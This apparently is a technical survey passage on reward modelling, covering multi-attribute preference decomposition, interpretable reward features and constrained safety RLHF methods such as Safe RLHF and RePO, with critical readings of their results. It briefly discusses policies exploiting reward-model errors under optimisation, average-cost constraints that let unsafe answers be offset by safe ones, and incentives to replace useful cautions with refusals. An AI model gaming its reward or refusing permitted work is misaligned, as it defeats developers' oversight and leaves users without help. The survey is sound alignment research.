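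PCA makes almost no use of the preference labels. It works from an average of the products $zz^\top$, and swapping the chosen and rejected answers turns $z$ into $-z$, which leaves each product unchanged because $(-z)(-z)^\top = zz^\top$. The labels affect the result only when the procedure subtracts the mean difference vector, which removes the average preference. The components therefore describe how answers differ, and the new user's choices are needed to determine which differences matter.

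Luo and colleagues offer a theoretical link to preference learning. They approximate the gradient of the Bradley–Terry objective for small score differences, add a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights, and conclude that the best direction satisfies $\Sigma w = (2\lambda/c)\,w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the difference vectors. That would make it a principal component. But they leave $c$ unspecified, and its value is $-1/4$. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the only solution is $w = 0$, which leaves the method's results as the only support for it.

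### Real gains and lucky heads

Luo and colleagues ran PCA on 550,000 preference pairs and tested the resulting heads on RPR, a dataset that compares answers on specific criteria such as humour or scientific rigour. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model as the backbone, the best head for humour ranked 96.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 69.0% for a single head trained on the same preference data.

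Picking the best of 100 heads by their scores on the test data inflates the best head's score. If all 100 heads were guessing, and a researcher could flip the sign of each one, the best would still get about 65% of the 84 humour pairs right. The last column of the table gives a stricter baseline, which is the best score to expect from 100 heads if each were truly as accurate as the single trained head and their errors were independent.

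| Attribute | Test pairs | Single trained head | Best component head | Luckiest of 100 equal heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 89 | 0.506 | 0.798 | 0.64 |
| Storytelling | 80 | 0.662 | 0.825 | 0.79 |
| Linguistic creativity | 104 | 0.817 | 0.885 | 0.91 |
| Scientific rigour | 84 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.96 |
| Humour | 84 | 0.690 | 0.964 | 0.81 |

The gains on humour and user-friendliness are too large to be due to chance. The gain on storytelling is borderline, and selection alone could explain the gain on linguistic creativity.

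A second experiment avoids choosing a head by its test score. Luo and colleagues used five test examples per attribute to weight all 100 heads, and repeated this with 20 different draws of examples. They also ran the procedure on 100 heads with random weights. The table gives average accuracy on RPR.

| Backbone | Single trained head | Random heads, reweighted | Component heads, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
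| Gemma reward model, 2 billion | 0.714 | 0.848 | 0.900 |
| Llama 3 reward model, 8 billion | 0.844 | 0.823 | 0.931 |
| Gemma 2 chat model, 9 billion | 0.746 | 0.630 | 0.796 |

On the smallest model, random heads account for 13.4 of the 18.6 points gained, and they reach 0.907 on humour alone. Most of the gain therefore comes from the five examples of what the user wants, and PCA adds about five points. PCA matters much more with the chat model, which had no reward-model training. On that model, random heads do worse than the single trained head.

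The heads still have no attribute labels. In the Gemma reward model, head 9 is best at both humour and user-friendliness, and head 12 is best at both storytelling and linguistic creativity. Luo and colleagues did not examine the heads by hand, so calling head 9 a humour head would go beyond their evidence.

### Mixtures of reward models

Instead of looking for directions of variation, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, assume that the pairs come from $K$ hidden groups of people, each with its own reward function. The probability that answer $a$ beats answer $b$ on prompt $x$ is then a weighted average of $K$ Bradley–Terry models:

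$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,a) - r_k(x,b)\big)$$

Each $r_k$ is a linear head on a frozen backbone. A small router network, similar to ArmoRM's gate, sets the weights $\pi_k(x)$ from the prompt. Training fits the heads and the router together, with an extra term that discourages the router from putting all its weight on one head.

Shen and colleagues prove that a single Bradley–Terry model has an error it can't remove when the groups disagree. If every group makes up at least a share $\rho$ of the choices on every prompt, the model's loss exceeds the loss of someone who knows each rater's group and its true preferences by at least

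$$2\rho K \cdot \mathrm{Var}(p_1, \dots, p_K)$$

averaged over prompts, where $p_k$ is group $k$'s average probability of preferring the first answer. Suppose two equal groups prefer answer A with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The variance is 0.16, so the bound is $2 \times 0.5 \times 2 \times 0.16 = 0.32$. The true gap is slightly larger. A single model can do no better than predict 0.5, for a loss of 0.69, while someone who knew the groups would have a loss of 0.33.

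This bound applies to any model that has to predict a choice without knowing who made it, including a mixture model. With equal weights on its two heads, a mixture model predicts $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$, the same as the single model. Extra heads can reduce the error only if something indicates which head to use.

MiCRo gets that information in a second stage of training. Shen and colleagues add to each prompt a description of what the user wants, such as clear and easy-to-follow instructions, and retrain the router on 50 such examples per attribute. For each example, they multiply each head's current weight by $p_k^{1/\tau}$, where $p_k$ is the probability that head gave to the observed choice, and rescale the weights to add up to 1. The router then learns to predict the new weights. With $\tau = 1$, if two equally weighted heads gave probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 to the observed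 choice, their new weights would be 2/3 and 1/3. Shen and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.001 or lower, which puts nearly all the weight on the head that gave the choice the highest probability.

The table shows average accuracy across nine attributes in RPR and five in HelpSteer2.

| | RPR | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single head | 0.659 | 0.763 |
| MiCRo, best head for each attribute | 0.921 | 0.811 |
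| MiCRo, weights set by the router | 0.822 | 0.783 |

The middle row needs the test labels to pick a head for each attribute, so the last row better indicates how well the method would work in practice. But the last row also uses a small set of attribute labels, in the form of 50 descriptions per attribute.

The training data also favoured the method. Shen and colleagues built the RPR and HelpSteer2 training pairs from ratings of individual attributes, then removed the attribute names. They labelled the answer with the higher rating for an attribute as chosen, so if one answer rated higher for correctness and the other for verbosity, the same two answers appeared twice with opposite labels. This built the attributes into the data and meant that a single head had to fit contradictory labels.

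When Shen and colleagues instead trained the heads on preference-700K, a large collection of ordinary preference datasets, the routed model scored 0.811 on RPR and a single head scored 0.800, so the advantage shrank from 16 points to about one. Ordinary preference data may contain fewer distinct tastes, or the method may have more trouble separating them.

Even when the data is built around known attributes, the heads don't match them one to one. Among the ten heads trained on RPR, three are accurate on clarity, scientific rigour and factual accuracy but do far worse than chance on creativity. Head 4 gets every clarity pair right but only a third of the creativity pairs. Six others show roughly the reverse pattern. The remaining head does well on most attributes, including humour (94%) and rigour (89%). The mixture seems to have learned a contrast between factual and creative writing, with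 some variations, rather than nine separate qualities.

Knowing who made each choice would help to separate tastes. *LoRe*, a 2025 method by Bose, Xiong and colleagues, learns from comparisons grouped by user. All users share a small set of basis reward functions, and user $u$ has a personal set of weights on them:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_{ub}\, r_b(x,y)$$

The method is called low-rank because a table of every user's reward for every answer would have a rank of at most $B$. For a new user, a developer keeps the basis functions fixed and estimates only $B$ weights from a few comparisons. Decomposed Reward Models also give each user a set of weights, but their heads are fixed before any individual's choices are used. LoRe learns its basis functions partly from the differences between users, so its training data must record which user made each choice. Many public datasets don't include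 this information.

### Describing the differences in words

A head that predicts choices well is of limited use if developers can't tell what it responds to. Movva, Milli and colleagues aim for features with readable descriptions in *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2026). They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses a vector as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary.

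1. A text-embedding model turns both answers in a pair into vectors, and the autoencoder learns 32 features that reconstruct the difference between them. About four features are active for a typical pair. A positive value means that the first answer has more of the feature, and a negative value that the second does.
2. GPT-5 looks at five pairs with large values of a feature and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis".
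3. A smaller model reads the description and marks which answer in 300 other pairs fits it better. Movva and colleagues keep the description only if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's values.
4. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after adjusting for length.

The first three steps use no preference labels. They find what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the ways in which a dataset's answers differ. The regression then finds the expressed preferences. If the answers in each pair never differ in honesty, adding labels can't show how much raters care about it.

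Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing most questions with an objectively correct answer. These are some of the features they found.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
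| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

The features predict preferences with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.672, where guessing gives 0.5 and a reward model fine-tuned on the same data reaches 0.766. A few readable features therefore capture much of what is predictable, but they also miss a good deal of it.

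The table also shows why mixing datasets can cause trouble. Raters for HH-RLHF tended to reject answers that helped with violent or illegal requests, while users of LMArena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers, tended to vote against refusals. Movva and colleagues took the LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and swapped the chosen and rejected answers. Swapping 1,000 pairs raised the score of a reward model trained on the data from 8.9% to 46.2% on the safety section of RewardBench 2, without significantly changing its accuracy in the other sections.

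The gain of 37 percentage points is in reward model accuracy, and Movva and colleagues did not train a policy with the repaired model. That model is also still weak on safety, since guessing would give 25% accuracy. But the experiment shows that a named feature can help a developer find the specific labels that do harm.

An attribute's name and win rate don't explain why raters prefer an answer. Movva and colleagues read the pairs behind the −34 points for sustainability in Community Alignment and concluded that the answers had brought up sustainability where it wasn't relevant. A dislike of environmentalism seems a less likely reason, since 75% of the raters place themselves at the centre or on the left. A reward model trained on this data might wrongly penalise mentions of sustainability in answers to questions about the environment.

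### Sparse features inside a reward model

Movva and colleagues analyse a dataset. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build the autoencoder into the reward model itself. Their model, SARM, cuts a Llama 3 model off at its middle layer and passes the last token's vector through an autoencoder that they trained on web text. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the autoencoder has 65,536 features and keeps only the 192 strongest for each answer. A linear head adds them up:

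$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its learned weight. A developer can list exactly how much each active feature raised or lowered a score, which isn't possible with an ordinary backbone's vector because its individual entries rarely have a clear meaning.

The feature descriptions are less exact than the arithmetic. GPT-4o named the features from examples of text that activated them. It linked one positively weighted feature to communication, privacy and ethical considerations, but one of the three examples shown is the stock sentence "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask," so the feature may partly reward polite closings. Another feature, labelled derogatory and offensive, responds to a mild joke about tourists in a bar.

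On RewardBench 2, the largest SARM scored 73.6, compared with 66.5 for ArmoRM and 71.8 for an 8-billion-parameter scalar Skywork model. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size lowered SARM's score to 68.4. The learned features therefore improve accuracy, though this result doesn't show that their names are right.

Zhang and colleagues also tried changing SARM's preferences by multiplying the weight of the feature most associated with safety. Scores for the preferred answers to safety prompts rose, and the distribution of all other scores barely moved. Those other scores included both the rejected answers to safety prompts and all answers from the other domains, so the result doesn't show whether the model became better at ranking safe answers above unsafe ones.

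*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) has a similar aim but selects its features with preference labels. It counts how often each feature of an existing autoencoder is active in chosen and in rejected answers, then keeps the 128 features most associated with chosen answers and the 128 most associated with rejected ones. The reward model measures how far an answer's vector points along the directions of these 256 features, and a small network turns the measurements into a score.

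| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| The whole vector | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Replacing the selected directions with random ones lowers accuracy by only 1.4 to 2.9 points. The backbone's vector contains so much information about these preferences that almost any 256 measurements of it predict them nearly as well. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the selected directions correspond to meaningful attributes. The final network also has a hidden layer, which makes each direction's contribution harder to determine than in SARM.

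### Starting from the words

A developer can also write the features down first and use the preference pairs only to weight them. *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) uses 13 chosen features, including factuality, readability and repetitiveness. A prompted language model scores every answer on each feature, and a logistic regression on the score differences finds the weights that best predict people's choices. Developers can't use this method to discover attributes they didn't think of, but every score has a stated meaning.

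Go and colleagues tested whether such models resist over-optimisation. They labelled data with a gold reward model, trained compositional and standard scalar proxies on those labels, and used each proxy for best-of-$n$ selection, with $n$ up to 256. The compositional proxies' scores stayed closer to the gold scores, and the gold scores began to fall behind at a larger $n$.

Claude 2 also compared best-of-16 answers with randomly selected ones. Both the scalar model and one of the compositional models used Flan-T5 with 3 billion parameters. On HH-RLHF, the compositional model's choices won 74.2% of the time and the scalar model's 58.8%. On a dataset of online questions, the figures were 58.0% and 56.4%, a difference smaller than the standard errors.

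The robustness may come more from training few parameters than from using several attributes. The regression in these experiments fits only 14 coefficients, whereas the scalar model fine-tunes the whole language model on the same 10,000 to 20,000 pairs and can fit far more noise. The optimisation was also mild, since best-of-256 has a KL divergence of about 4.5 from the starting model. A policy trained against the prompted scorer for longer could learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

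*Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice of features. GPT-4o compares each text with five others and proposes yes-or-no features that set it apart. The method then merges near-duplicates and drops rare features. From those left, it adds one feature at a time, choosing the one that most helps a second language model predict the original text, until no further feature helps or the list reaches a set length. Preference models built on these features were about as accurate and robust as those built on the hand-chosen features of Go and colleagues.

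The selection step picks features that help reconstruct a text, whether or not people care about them. For example, an answer's topic helps predict its wording but may not affect which of two answers a reader prefers. As with PCA, a later step has to relate the features to readers' choices.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, ask a language model for reasons to pick either option, condense them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, and have the model compare options on each one. A regression then finds the direction in an embedding space that best matches each dimension. The method infers a person's preferences as a short vector of weights $\theta$, one for each dimension, and lets the person correct those weights.

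After each choice, the participant sees what the system has inferred, for example that they love emotional depth in a film, and can correct it. The corrections form a second estimate $\bar\theta$, and the final weights minimise

$$\text{loss on choices} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta - \bar\theta\|^2$$

A larger $\mu$ gives the corrections more influence relative to the choices.

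Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films, with 20 choices per person. When restricted to the named dimensions, without any corrections, the model predicted held-out choices 8.1 points better on dilemmas and 6.8 points better on films than when restricted to the same number of random directions. The named dimensions did better than PCA on dilemmas and about as well on films.

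When participants could only confirm or remove an inference, their corrections raised accuracy by a further 4.5 points on dilemmas but did not raise it on films. When they could change the inference's strength on a five-level scale, accuracy rose by 2.3 points on dilemmas and 2.6 on films.

These experiments did not involve chatbot answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues also extracted 15 dimensions from such answers, including conciseness and actionability, but these overlapped more with one another and covered only 6% of the variation in the embeddings, compared with 15% for the ten dimensions of the moral dilemmas. It is still unclear whether people could usefully edit a reward model's weights for these dimensions.

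### Why pairs do not fix a unique set of attributes

All these methods have to make assumptions that the preference data cannot check. Suppose a reward gives equal weight to correctness $c$ and brevity $b$:

$$r = 0.5c + 0.5b$$

The same reward can be written as $0.5d_1 + 0d_2$, using two other attributes, $d_1 = c + b$ and $d_2 = c - b$. Both versions give every answer the same score and so predict the same choices, which means that no number of additional pairs could provide evidence for one over the other. A developer would still read them very differently. In the first, correctness and brevity are separate qualities that can be weighted independently, while the second rewards a single quality that might be called "crisp accuracy".

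Data from several people narrow the possibilities without removing the problem. Suppose one person's reward is $0.8c + 0.2b$ and another's is $0.2c + 0.8b$. In terms of the new attributes, these are $0.5d_1 + 0.3d_2$ and $0.5d_1 - 0.3d_2$. The two people's choices show that preferences vary along at least two dimensions, but not which two axes to use. More generally, if $r = w^\top s$ for a vector of attribute scores $s$, then for any invertible matrix $A$

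$$w^\top s = (A^{-\top} w)^\top (A s)$$

so the attributes $As$ with suitably adjusted weights fit just as well. This applies to LoRe's basis functions too, unless the developer restricts the weights.

Each method relies on an extra assumption to choose one set of axes. PCA requires the axes to be at right angles and orders them by variance, but there is no obvious reason for human values to be perpendicular. When two components have nearly the same variance, a small change in the data can also rotate both of them. Sparse autoencoders favour axes for which each pair of responses differs on only a few. This is a more plausible assumption about language, and Movva and colleagues found that it gives more readable results. On average, 19.6 of their 32 features got a description that passed the check, compared with 4.9 of 32 principal components of the same embeddings. Methods that start from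 words use axes that a language model can already name.

When raters in anonymous preference data split evenly between two answers, they may form two groups with strong opposite tastes, or they may all be indifferent. A single choice from each rater can't distinguish the two cases, but repeated choices by the same people can, because people with strong tastes would choose consistently.

### Checking stability and names

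To check stability, a developer can split the prompts into two halves, run the whole method on each half, and apply both sets of heads to a third set of answer pairs. The order and signs of the heads can change between runs, so they can't be matched by position. Instead, the developer can correlate every head from one run with every head from the other and match them one to one to maximise the total absolute correlation. Matching heads from random directions in the same way gives a baseline. If individual heads fail to match but each set as a whole predicts the other's scores well, the method has found a stable space of preferences with arbitrary axes. Such heads shouldn't be given names, though they may still be useful for personalisation.

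Movva and colleagues ran a lighter version of this check on HH-RLHF with a second random seed and a different embedding model. They matched features by the similarity of their descriptions, and the matches they show are close. But nearest-neighbour matching gives every feature a match, however poor, and 32 features from one dataset probably include several about refusing or asking questions, so some matches would probably be close anyway. The paper does not report how often a match fails.

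Their test of the feature descriptions is also lenient. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is significant, so a description can pass while accounting for only 3% of the feature's variance. The average correlation over all 32 features was 0.33, or 11% of the variance. The test also uses only pairs in which the feature is active, so it can't detect answers that fit the description but leave the feature at zero. A stricter test would include inactive pairs and require a minimum correlation as well as significance.

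User approval doesn't establish that an inferred attribute is accurate. In the film experiment by Wojtowicz and colleagues, participants who could confirm or remove inferences clearly preferred the summaries of their taste that resulted, even though their corrections had not made the model better at predicting their choices. A plausible name for an attribute can be convincing but inaccurate, so a developer should first test it on new answers written to vary only the named quality, as with a head trained on attribute labels.

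## Separate cost models and safety constraints

To use harmlessness in a weighted sum, a developer has to decide how many points of helpfulness make up for one point of harm. Few people could defend a particular number, and Bradley–Terry scores have no natural scale to base it on. It is easier to set a limit on harm and maximize helpfulness within it. A weighted sum also keeps rewarding reductions in harm after an answer is already safe, so a policy can raise its score by replacing a useful caution with a refusal. A limit removes this incentive once the policy is safe enough.

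Llama 2 used a hand-made rule of this kind for single answers, switching to the safety score when that score fell below 0.15. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) instead wrote the limit into the training objective.

### A cost model with a meaningful zero

Dai and colleagues collected labels with the BeaverTails scheme and trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. A second network of the same size, the cost model, learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safe or unsafe labels. Its loss for one pair is

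$$L = -\log\sigma(c_1 - c_2) - \log\sigma(s_1 c_1) - \log\sigma(s_2 c_2)$$

where $c_1$ is the cost of the more harmful answer, $c_2$ is the cost of the other one, and $s$ is $+1$ for an unsafe answer and $-1$ for a safe one. The first term is a Bradley–Terry loss that ranks the two answers by harm. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe answers below it, as if the rater had compared each answer with an imaginary one exactly on the boundary.

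Suppose the cost model gives the careless answer about household cleaners, A, a cost of 0.5 and the cautious answer, B, a cost of −1.0. The ranking term is 0.20 and the sign terms for A and B are 0.47 and 0.31, for a total of 0.99. Adding 2 to both costs leaves the ranking term at 0.20. But B, which is safe, now has a cost of 1.0, so its sign term rises from 0.31 to 1.31 and the total rises to 1.59. The sign terms therefore fix the position of zero, which the ranking term alone can't do, and a developer needs a fixed zero to set a limit.

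### The constraint and its multiplier

Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues judged this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost over prompts and answers:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c] \le \tau$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $\tau$ is the limit. To solve the problem, they used a Lagrangian, a standard device that turns a constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight:

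$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[c] - \tau)$$

The weight $\lambda$, called the Lagrange multiplier, can't be negative. Training alternates between two steps.

1. With $\lambda$ held fixed, PPO updates the policy to increase $r - \lambda c$, with the usual KL penalty.
2. The algorithm estimates the average cost of recent answers and adjusts the multiplier by $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \alpha(\mathbb{E}[c] - \tau))$, where $\alpha$ is a step size.

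Suppose the multiplier $\lambda$ is 1.00, the step size is 0.1 and the average cost is 0.8 above the limit. The multiplier rises by $0.1 \times 0.8$, to 1.08, and harm counts for slightly more in the next policy update. If the average cost then drops to 0.5 below the limit, the multiplier falls to 1.03. Dai and colleagues instead update the logarithm of $\lambda$, which keeps it positive and gives 1.083 after the first step. They also divide the whole objective by $1 + \lambda$, so cost's share of the total weight rises from 50% to about 52% in that step.

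During each update, the policy is still trained to maximise a weighted sum, so a very helpful answer can make up for being harmful. With the constraint, the developer sets a limit on harm instead of choosing the weight, and training searches for a weight that meets the limit.

### Safe RLHF's experiments

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, an early chat model based on Meta's first LLaMA, and ran three rounds of training. In each round, they generated answers with the current model, collected labels, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the policy. From the second round, they also wrote prompts designed to get past the model's existing safety training. The limit $\tau$ was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

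Crowdworkers marked 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers on the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% for the final model. Dai and colleagues also calculated Elo ratings from human judges' pairwise comparisons of the models. The final model scored 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness, which correspond to expected win rates of about 89% and 80%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points. Some of the evaluation prompts came from the same adversarial exercises as the training prompts, so the harm rate on unfamiliar attacks could be higher.

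When crowdworkers gave a single overall preference between first-round answers instead of ranking helpfulness and safety separately, conventional RLHF on those labels improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. The workers also agreed less often on overall preference (61.65% of the time) than on separate rankings of helpfulness (69.00%) and safety (66.53%).

Dai and colleagues then replaced the changing multiplier with a fixed weight on cost, and tried 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The extreme weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but those models improved less than the Safe RLHF model, as judged by GPT-4.

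In theory, the right fixed weight should do just as well. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) proves that for an average-cost limit with a KL penalty, minimising over the multiplier gives the same optimum as the constrained problem, so the best constrained policy is also the best policy for one particular fixed weight. Safe RLHF's advantage probably comes from finding a suitable weight between those on the list, or from varying the weight during a training run that stops well short of the optimum. It saves a developer from searching for a weight, but a weighted sum could reach the same trade-offs.

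### When safe answers pay for unsafe ones

A policy's average cost can meet a limit while many of its individual answers exceed it. If half of the answers have a cost of −2 and half have a cost of +2, the average is zero, which satisfies $\tau = 0$. The multiplier then stops rising, even though half of the answers are unsafe. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". They took a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training it further under an average-cost constraint did not make it safer.

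Liu and colleagues' results contain a similar case. Their method trains on preference pairs relabelled according to $r - \lambda c$. They recommend a version with $\lambda = 0.4$ because it keeps the average cost below a limit of zero and has a higher reward than their version with $\lambda = 1$ (4.26 instead of 2.90). Its average cost was −0.58, with a standard deviation of 16.70. If the costs were normally distributed, about 49% of its answers would be on the unsafe side of zero. The version with $\lambda = 1$ had an average cost of −9.47, which is much further below the limit.

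A stricter limit therefore reduces compensation, but it also asks for safer answers to prompts where the model was already safe enough.

### Penalising only the unsafe answers

Peng and colleagues' method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each cost $c$ with $\max(c, 0)$. A safe answer contributes zero, however low its cost, so it can't offset an unsafe one. In the example with costs of −2 and +2, the average penalty is 1 instead of 0. With a step size of 0.1, $\lambda$ rises from 1.00 to 1.10, whereas Safe RLHF's rule would leave it unchanged.

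In each batch, RePO optimizes helpfulness alone on safe answers and helpfulness minus $\lambda$ times the cost on unsafe ones. Because the average penalty is never negative, $\lambda$ can only rise, and Peng and colleagues cap it. They prove that the uncapped problem is equivalent to requiring every answer to be safe. With the cap, unsafe answers are penalized but still possible.

The experiments compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, which trains on preference pairs for helpfulness and safety one after the other. The table gives the change in average reward and the share of answers that two graders called safe.

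| Starting model and method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, untrained | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, untrained | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
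| SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

On Llama, Safe RLHF lowered the average cost to −6.92, far below zero, but 23% of its answers were still unsafe according to the same cost model. RePO reduced that share to 8.5% and kept the reward slightly above its starting level. The Llama comparison is cleaner than the one on Alpaca-7B, where Peng and colleagues used Safe RLHF and SACPO models that other researchers had already trained.

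The cost model's percentages overstate the safety of every method trained against it, including RePO, which used the same cost model in training and evaluation. GPT-4 rated far fewer answers safe, but mostly on different prompts, so the gap does not directly measure the cost model's error. However, RePO also led in GPT-4's ratings for both starting models.

### Guarding against sampling error

Even if a developer is content with a limit on the average cost, the average over a sample of answers may be lower than the true average. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) address this with HC-RLHF, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They set some prompts aside and train on the rest under a pessimistic constraint, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. They use the prompts they set aside to calculate an upper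 confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns no model, and the developer can keep the old one.

Suppose a policy has an average cost of −0.3 on the held-out prompts, with a standard deviation of 10, and the developer accepts a 10% risk of error. With 4,000 prompts, the upper bound on the average cost is $-0.3 + 1.28 \times 10/\sqrt{4000}$, or about −0.10, so the policy meets a cost limit of zero. With 400 prompts, the bound is 0.34 and the policy fails.

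In 30 trials with a 10% risk setting, HC-RLHF never returned a model above the cost limit. A method with a true failure rate of 10% would have about a 4% chance of no failures in 30 trials. In a second experiment, Chittepu and colleagues trained one model per method at each of five limits. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12. GPT-4 also compared the two methods' answers to 100 test prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's answer more helpful on 55 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 30, and HC-RLHF's more harmless on 46 and Safe RLHF's on 29, with the rest tied.

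HC-RLHF's guarantee still concerns average cost, so it does not prevent compensation. It also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test, which an attacker has no reason to do. Chittepu and colleagues also dropped the sign terms from the cost model's loss, so zero has no fixed meaning. A confidence bound below zero therefore doesn't show that the average answer is safe in the raters' sense.

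### Limiting the worst outcomes

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare whole distributions of cost instead of averages. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), sorts the costs of the new policy's answers from lowest to highest and does the same for the starting model. If $Q(q)$ is the cost below which a fraction $q$ of the answers fall, the constraint is

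$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{start}}(q) - Q_{\text{new}}(q),\ 0\big)\,dq \ \ge\ \kappa$$

The weights $w(q)$ determine how much each part of the distribution counts. A developer who worries about rare disasters can put all the weight on the most harmful few per cent of answers. The resulting average over these answers is called conditional value at risk (CVaR).

With equal weights, RAD's constraint can be looser than a limit on the average cost, because it counts only improvements. Suppose every answer from the starting model costs 0, while half of the new policy's answers cost −20 and half cost +2. Averaged over all answers, the improvements amount to 10. That satisfies $\kappa = 10$, the value Chittepu and colleagues used, even though half of the answers became worse and the average cost fell by only 9. Their guarantee therefore depends on the new policy not being worse in any part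 of the distribution. They report that cases where it is worse usually fade as training converges.

Seven versions of RAD were trained on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, with three random seeds each. According to the cost model, five had a higher share of safe answers than Safe RLHF and two had a lower one. The table shows four of them. The last column gives results on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts, with GPT-4o-mini judging which answer was less harmful.

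| Method | Safe answers | Wins / ties / losses against Safe RLHF on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0 / 22.2 / 39.8 |
| RAD, one quantile only | 88% | 39.6 / 28.6 / 31.8 |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 28.6 / 46.5 / 24.9 |
| RAD, weights rising exponentially | 96% | 28.0 / 52.2 / 19.9 |

The gains came from giving more weight to the harmful end of the distribution, which fits the objection to averages. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, but its worst answers had lower costs. It was less helpful than Safe RLHF, while the exponential version was about as helpful. The HarmBench differences are small compared with the variation between seeds, which reached several percentage points for most versions.

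### A fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, remove the changing multiplier. Their objective is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\,\max(\mathbb{E}[c] - \tau,\ 0)$$

with a constant $\lambda$. The formula looks like RePO's, but it takes the maximum after averaging the costs. Costs of −2 and +2 therefore cancel before the penalty applies, and Pandit and colleagues state that their method enforces safety on average and not for each answer.

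A large enough fixed penalty keeps any violation of the limit small. The best policy that respects the limit incurs no penalty, and the policy that maximises the new objective must score at least as well on that objective. Its penalty therefore can't exceed the extra reward it gains by breaking the limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 5, that extra reward is at most 5, so with $\lambda = 50$ the average cost can exceed the limit by at most $5/50 = 0.1$. Pandit and colleagues state their theorem for rewards that can also be negative, which doubles the possible difference in reward and therefore the penalty needed.

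In practice, they chose a moderate $\lambda$ by experiment, without using the range of the rewards, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a safety level for the models they trained. They also replaced the cost model with a classifier trained on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe. Human judges preferred the resulting policy to Safe RLHF's in 54% of comparisons for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness, with ties counted as half a win. Since both the penalty and the cost model changed, it is unclear how much the fixed penalty contributed.

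### Training directly on safety labels

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids reinforcement learning. It applies the Bradley–Terry loss directly to the policy, scoring each answer by how much more likely the policy is to write it than the starting model is. SafeDPO adds safety to DPO by editing the data. According to *Suan* (2026), each preference pair needs two extra labels, one for each answer, to record whether that answer is safe.

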